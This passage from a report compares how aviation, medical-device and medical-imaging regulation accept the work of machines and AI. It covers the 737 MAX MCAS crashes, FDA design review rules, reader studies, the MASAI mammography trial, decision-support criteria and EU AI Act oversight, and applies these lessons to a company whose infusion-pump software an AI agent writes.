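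The spoiler software therefore stays under DO-178C and DO-330, even though an AI agent wrote it. If the company instead trained a model to decide when to raise the spoilers, the company would need the kind of evidence the new documents describe, and NPA 2025-07 would probably exclude the system as too dangerous.

ISO 22440, a draft international standard from outside aviation, may address AI design tools more directly. According to workshop slides from ELISA, a project on the use of Linux in safety applications, it has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

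### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The best-known recent failure of this approval system involved a human-designed aircraft, the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed within five months, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down.

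Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When a sensor reported too high an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to lower the nose. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both flights that crashed, that sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS responded as its designers had specified. Tracing the code to its requirements and running every required test would not have exposed the mistake, because it was in the requirements.

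Boeing's engineers had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. They assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the stabiliser's movement and correct it, and they rated the failure as "major" in normal flight. If they had rated it catastrophic, the rules would not have let the design depend on a single sensor.

In September 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board reported how Boeing had tested this assumption. Boeing's test pilots faced unwanted stabiliser movement in a simulator, but Boeing did not simulate the sensor fault that would cause it. On the real flights, that fault also set off a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude. The pilots had to find the cause among these while the nose kept going down. The board noted that Boeing's assumptions followed guidance from the FAA, which had not clearly told manufacturers to consider several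 alerts at once.

Boeing also had contrary evidence of its own. The House transportation committee's final report, from September 2020, describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and considered the result catastrophic. The usual assumption was that a pilot would respond in about four seconds. The committee found that Boeing employees with delegated FAA authority knew of the result, but that the company did not tell the FAA.

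The reviewers also had incomplete information about the design. MCAS originally worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, Boeing extended it to lower speeds and allowed up to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew about this change, but that key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training said they did not. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, concluded in October 2019 that the certification documents had never presented MCAS as one complete function. Information about it was scattered, so a reviewer could have read one document carefully without understanding the danger.

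The reviewers had far more expertise than the pump manager, but experts can judge only what they see, so independent review may not catch a faulty design. An AI agent could create the same problem without intending to hide anything, for example by changing a limit in one file and leaving the old number in the safety analysis. The company should therefore check that the safety analysis describes the version it is about to release. A manager can do part of this herself by comparing the important limits in that version with those in the analysis.

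Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. For critical design features of large airliners, the FAA must now review and validate the underlying assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates findings of compliance. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that move the flight controls without direct input from a pilot. The FAA must also approve the employees whom companies that design aircraft select to exercise its authority, and companies may not interfere with those employees' work.

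These changes address the right weaknesses, but the FAA can validate only the assumptions it knows about. Someone still has to notice that "the pilot will correct it" is an assumption and write it down. If an AI writes the requirements, the company could have pilots review them before coding starts and mark every sentence that depends on somebody's reaction.

Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors, to act only once for each high-angle event, and never to move the stabiliser so far that pilots cannot counter it with the control column. Before the FAA lifted its grounding in November 2020, authorities from the United States, Canada, Europe and Brazil evaluated the new training with airline pilots of varying experience. Boeing's original assumption needed a similar test, with ordinary crews and all the alarms sounding.

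## What medical imaging requires before a machine's work is accepted

AI that reads medical images has to be accepted twice. The maker and a regulator decide whether the product is good enough to sell, and then a clinician decides, for each patient, whether to believe its reading. The clinician's decision is needed because even a very good product will be wrong about some patients. By contrast, once regulators have approved the spoiler software, nobody has to approve each movement of the spoilers.

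*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (Elnaeem, 2026) reports that the FDA's public list included more than 1,400 AI devices by the end of 2025, with more in radiology than in any other specialty. Unlike the infusion pump, these devices contain a trained model, but the same US design rules cover both because they apply to every device in the FDA's two higher-risk classes.

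### Design review since February 2026

In a design review, people from different parts of a company examine a design at set stages and decide whether it meets its requirements. Tartal's FDA training slides, *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, use the example of a device that has to be "portable". The team first recorded the weight as 3 lb ± 1 kg, then noticed the mixed units and changed it to 3 lb ± 1 lb. At a later review, the team realised that lifeguards and coastguards would carry the device along with other equipment, and added a requirement that the device fit into a particular emergency bag. Any careful reader could have caught the mixed units, but thinking of the bag took some knowledge of how lifeguards work.

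Until February 2026, the US rule 21 CFR 820.30(e) required every design review to include someone without direct responsibility for the stage under review. The rule that replaced it dropped this requirement and incorporates ISO 13485, an international standard for quality management at medical device companies. Clause 7.3.5 of that standard calls for design reviews to include representatives of the functions concerned with the stage, along with other specialists.

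Several commenters pointed out the difference before the rule became final. In 2024, the FDA agreed that the explicit requirement was gone and said manufacturers may choose whom to include. An official repeated this at a town hall in January 2026 and added that the agency expects companies to include people who can provide "meaningful oversight", according to the transcript of the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026).

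The pump company could therefore hold a review in which every reviewer had helped direct the AI agent, without breaking an explicit rule. An inspector might still ask how such a review provided meaningful oversight, but a project manager with a deadline can argue against an expectation more easily than against a requirement. The company should keep the old requirement in its own procedures, since using an independent reviewer takes only a few hours per stage.

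Under the new rule, FDA inspectors can read a company's internal audits and management reviews, which the old rule let companies withhold. Some commenters worried that this would lead companies to write less complete reports. The FDA replied that other countries' regulators already see these records.

### Software safety classes

IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, sorts software by the harm that a failure could contribute to. When developers choose a class, they must assume that the software will fail, which avoids the need to estimate a failure rate that they probably couldn't support. The classes, as amended in 2015, are:

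| Class | Possible harm, after counting safeguards outside the software | Main work required |
|---|---|---|
| A | No unacceptable risk | Planning, written requirements, tests of the whole system |
| B | Injury that is not serious | Also a software architecture, checks of each unit, tests of units working together |
| C | Death or serious injury | Also a detailed design of each unit and its interfaces |

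The pump's dose control would normally be class C, and so would software that looks for cancer, if its mistakes could leave a cancer untreated. But a maker can count the work of hospital staff as a safeguard. It could argue that a radiologist examines every image anyway, so a cancer that the software misses will rarely go untreated.

That argument depends on how well the radiologist checks the machine's work. When Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists wrong suggestions about mammograms, even very experienced radiologists got most of those cases wrong. Boeing made a similar assumption about pilots, which allowed MCAS to depend on one sensor. Anyone reviewing the choice of class should ask which human actions it relies on and whether anyone has tested them.

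Higher safety classes in IEC 62304 require more design work and testing, but not the independent verification that DO-178C requires for aircraft software whose failure would be most dangerous. IEC 62304 also suits ordinary programs better than trained models, because a detailed design can show how a program calculates a dose but not why a neural network marked one shadow and ignored another. Most of the evidence that an imaging AI product works therefore has to come from measuring its performance.

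### How the FDA judges imaging AI

What a maker has to show depends on what it claims. A tool that only moves urgent scans up the queue can usually rely on tests of its own accuracy. If a tool marks possible abnormalities for a radiologist, the US regulation 21 CFR 892.2070 requires evidence that it improves readers' performance. Makers usually get this from a reader study:

1. The maker collects images for which biopsies or later examinations have established the right answer.
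2. Several clinicians read the images with the tool and without it, often with weeks between the two readings so that they forget the cases.
3. Statisticians compare the clinicians' accuracy under the two conditions, allowing for differences between readers and between cases.

Elnaeem describes such a study of Koios Decision Support, which assesses lesions on breast ultrasound. Fifteen physicians read 900 lesions with known outcomes. With the AI, their average score rose from 0.83 to 0.87 (guessing would score 0.5), and they agreed with each other more often. Elnaeem calls the gain modest and notes that the physicians worked under experimental conditions, without the live examination or clinical context.

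*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* notes that results may depend on whether the AI reads the images before, alongside or after the radiologist. A study in which physicians form their own opinion first is weak evidence of how the tool will perform in a hospital that shows them the AI's marks from the start.

The regulation for tools that mark abnormalities also requires enough cases from important groups, such as patients with other diseases and images from different machines, to estimate the tool's performance in each group. Separate results for each group can reveal a gap like the one between patients with and without chest drains, but only for groups that someone recorded.

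The FDA sometimes accepts a product for non-experts, within narrow limits. In 2020 it authorised Caption Guidance, software that guides users in moving an ultrasound probe to get good pictures of the heart. In the main study, which Elnaeem also describes, eight nurses with no ultrasound experience took a short course and scanned 240 patients. Experts found 98.8% of the scans good enough to judge the size of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, but only 57.5% good enough to judge the size of the inferior vena cava, a large vein. Because experts assessed the scans, the study did not test whether the nurses could interpret them.

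Makers can also get approval for future updates in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, the tests each must pass and the risks. An update that stays within the plan needs no new application. This speeds up improvements, but the same product may behave differently after an update. Elnaeem advises hospital departments to recheck automated measurements whenever the software version changes.

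After release, makers must include complaints and other information from users in their risk management, as an FDA official explained at the town hall. This works better for false alarms than for misses. A radiologist can report a false alarm the same day. If both she and the AI overlook a cancer, nobody may know for a year or two, and even then nobody may connect the miss with the software. The radiology societies therefore want hospitals to test a tool on patients like their own before introducing it, and to watch for changes in its accuracy afterwards.

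### Why a few hundred cases say little about a rare finding

Suppose a study uses 300 ordinary scans to test software for a finding that appears in 1 patient in 200. The study will contain 1.5 examples on average, with a 22% chance of containing none.

Makers get around this by adding extra images of patients who have the disease. That works for cancer in general, but not for a rare form of it. If a study includes 200 cancers and 1 in 50 is of the rare form, it has only four examples of that form. Even if the AI marks all four, the maker can claim with 95% confidence only that it misses less than 53% of such cancers, because software with a 53% miss rate would still find all four about 5% of the time.

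The 3/*p* rule requires about 60 examples without a miss to bring that limit down to 5%. If the rare form makes up 1 in 50 cancers, the maker would need 3,000 cancers to get 60 examples. If 6 women in 1,000 have a cancer when they come for screening, the maker would have to screen about 500,000 women to find that many. It can search hospital archives instead, but it has to know which rare form to look for.

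Adding readers doesn't solve this. Fifteen physicians who each read the four examples produce 60 readings of the same four cancers. If the AI's weakness would show up only in a fifth example, adding more physicians won't reveal it.

Failure on a rare cancer also barely changes the average score. If the AI scored 0.87 on common cancers but only guessed on the rare form, which makes up 2% of the total, its overall score would still be about 0.86.

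### Who may interpret a mammogram

In the United States, most hospitals decide for themselves which doctors may read which scans. Mammography is an exception, because regulations under the Mammography Quality Standards Act set minimum qualifications. A doctor who wants to interpret mammograms independently needs:

- a licence to practise medicine
- board certification in a suitable specialty, or at least three months of formal training in interpreting mammograms
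- at least 60 hours of documented education in mammography
- 240 examinations interpreted under direct supervision within a six-month period

To stay qualified, the doctor must interpret at least 960 examinations every 24 months and complete 15 hours of further education every 36 months. Before using a new type of mammography, she needs eight hours of training in it. A doctor who falls short of the 960 must read more cases under supervision before working independently again. Having an AI tool doesn't lower any of these requirements.

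These rules are much more specific than a demand for "competent" reviewers, but they set a minimum number of examinations, not of correct answers. If 6 in 1,000 screening mammograms show cancer, a set of 960 mammograms would include about six cancers, and a set of 240 would include one or two. A doctor could meet the requirement without seeing some kinds of cancer. Likewise, the company's senior programmer could approve 960 of the agent's changes and encounter only about five bad ones.

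The regulations partly make up for this with an outcomes audit. Clinics must follow up the mammograms that their doctors called suspicious and compare them with the biopsy results. If a clinic learns that a patient whose mammogram looked normal later had breast cancer, it must review the earlier images. But such patients may go elsewhere for treatment, so a clinic usually knows more about its false alarms than its misses.

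A person also has to take responsibility for the result. In the United States, the interpreting physician signs the final report. Elnaeem notes that in the United Kingdom, suitably trained sonographers, who perform ultrasound examinations, can issue their own reports within a defined scope. Elnaeem found no framework that transfers any share of this responsibility to the software.

### Double reading and the Swedish trial

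Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. If they disagree, they discuss the case or ask a third. In the United States, usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram. A second reader catches some cancers that the first missed, but radiologists' time is scarce, and almost all of the second reader's time is spent on women who don't have cancer.

The MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify which exams needed a second reader. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (2026). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's screening programme to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading.

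In the AI group, a commercial product scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read every mammogram scored 1 to 9, and two read every mammogram scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the last one. This rate is the closest a screening programme can get to a count of missed cancers, although some interval cancers grow only after the mammogram.

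| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse, which the researchers defined in advance as an interval cancer rate no more than 20% higher. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the result passed narrowly. AusDoc and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* both reported a 12% reduction, but the trial is also consistent with no reduction.

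The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it doesn't mean that the AI prevented many misses. The published rates imply that the AI group had about 76 more cancers found at screening than the other group (338 against 262) but only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). Even if both groups had had 93 interval cancers, the extra detections would have raised sensitivity to about 78%. Some of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced later, so finding them early may have helped. Others might never have caused harm, and two years of follow-up isn't long enough to tell which are which.

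The saving in work is clearer. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Using one reader instead of two for every woman would have saved about 50%, so the programme got most of that saving while keeping a second reader for the riskiest mammograms.

This sorting made cancers rarer among the mammograms that only one radiologist read, and people tend to miss rare targets. MASAI did not measure that effect separately, but its result includes it because the trial tested AI, sorting and radiologists together in ordinary work. That makes it better evidence about daily use than a reader study. However, the trial covered only one commercial product in one country's programme, and it did not replace any reader with someone who lacked radiology training.

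MASAI also shows how much work it takes to measure rare misses. The researchers followed nearly 106,000 women for two years and had about 175 interval cancers to compare. The pump company can't run a trial that large on its code reviews, but it can copy the outcome measure by tracing each fault found after release back to the review where it was missed.

### When a clinician can check the advice

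US law exempts some medical software from regulation as a device, on the theory that a doctor can check its advice. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The current version dates from 29 January 2026 and is guidance, so it does not bind companies. To be exempt, software must meet all four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from devices such as heart monitors.
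2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the maker state who should use the software and for which patients. The maker should also describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data it relies on and how well it performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the output should include anything that limits the recommendation, such as a missing test result. This would be a good standard for the AI agent's summaries of its code changes, which rarely list the information the agent lacked.

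The doctor also needs time to review the basis for the software's output. The FDA does not consider the fourth criterion met if the software is for critical, urgent decisions, because the doctor is unlikely to have that time. It cites automation bias as a reason, noting that people have less opportunity to consider other information when they must act quickly. The National Law Review reports that in its 2026 guidance the FDA dropped most of the earlier language that made such software automatically fail the third criterion, but still considers urgency under the fourth.

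Software that analyses images fails the first criterion, however clear its explanations are. Suppose a radiologist reports a suspicious lump on a scan, and a program compares her report with guidelines and drafts a follow-up recommendation. The program may not be regulated as a device. If it also analyses the scan to find the lump, it is a device, and its maker must follow the FDA's rules for devices.

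The law draws this line by the type of input, not by how hard the advice is to check. A radiologist can look at the spot the AI marked and form her own view, which may be easier than checking a risk score a program calculated from 20 test results. The law is stricter about images mainly because Congress wrote it that way and because the FDA had long regulated imaging products. But the stricter treatment has a practical benefit, because the AI's marks influence where the radiologist looks and she can't review a mark the AI failed to make.

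The fourth criterion concerns what the software is meant to make possible, so software can meet it even if busy doctors accept every recommendation without reading the explanation. The FDA says makers may sometimes need usability tests to see whether their approach works. Such a test would be more convincing if the maker included some wrong recommendations and counted how many of those the doctors rejected.

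### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act treats most AI in medical devices as high-risk. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The maker must enable those people to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, ignore or override that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the hospital or other user to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

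The Act doesn't specify how much training is enough or how many cases someone should have read. This lets it cover everything from X-rays to hiring software, but leaves the hospital to decide who is competent. Awareness of automation bias is a modest safeguard, because wrong advice can mislead even doctors trained in how AI works. Requiring that overseers have authority may help more, if it spares radiologists from justifying every disagreement with the AI.

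None of this applies to imaging AI yet. The duties for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices, were due to start in August 2027. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed them to 2 August 2028. Even then, the coding agent behind the infusion pump would probably fall outside Article 14, because the finished pump contains no AI.

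### What still depends on the reader's attention

Under the rules for imaging, a qualified doctor must read every US mammogram, and a named person must take responsibility for the report. Makers of many tools must also show that doctors perform better on average when using them. But no rule described here sets a minimum time for reading an image or requires doctors to show that they can catch the AI's mistakes.

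The hospitals that most need AI may also be the most at risk of relying on it too much. According to ecancer, the MASAI researchers suggest that staff shortages strengthen the case for using AI in screening. The radiology societies warn in their joint statement that automation bias may get worse when radiologists are tired or too few to supervise the AI properly. A hospital could use the time AI saves to let radiologists read more slowly, to give them more mammograms, or to employ fewer radiologists. MASAI's results would be a poor guide to the last two choices.

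Regulators could learn more about attention from the reader studies makers already run. Suppose radiologists read scans from 1,000 patients with cancer, and the AI marks 950 of the cancers. The figures below are invented and assume that the cancers the AI missed are no harder for people to find than the others.

| | Cancers | Found without the AI | Found with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI marked the cancer | 950 | 760 (80%) | 855 (90%) |
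| AI missed the cancer | 50 | 40 (80%) | 20 (40%) |
| All | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 875 (87.5%) |

The radiologists find 75 more cancers with the AI, so a regulator would be right to approve it. But they also miss 20 cancers that they would have found alone. The overall result doesn't show these misses, and the number missed would grow if radiologists trusted the AI more than they did in the study.

A maker could report the rows separately with almost no extra work, because the study has already produced the data. To estimate the middle row well, the study would need to include more cases that the AI gets wrong. The pump company can do the same with its planted faults by counting how many its reviewers catch among those the AI critic flagged and, separately, among those it passed.
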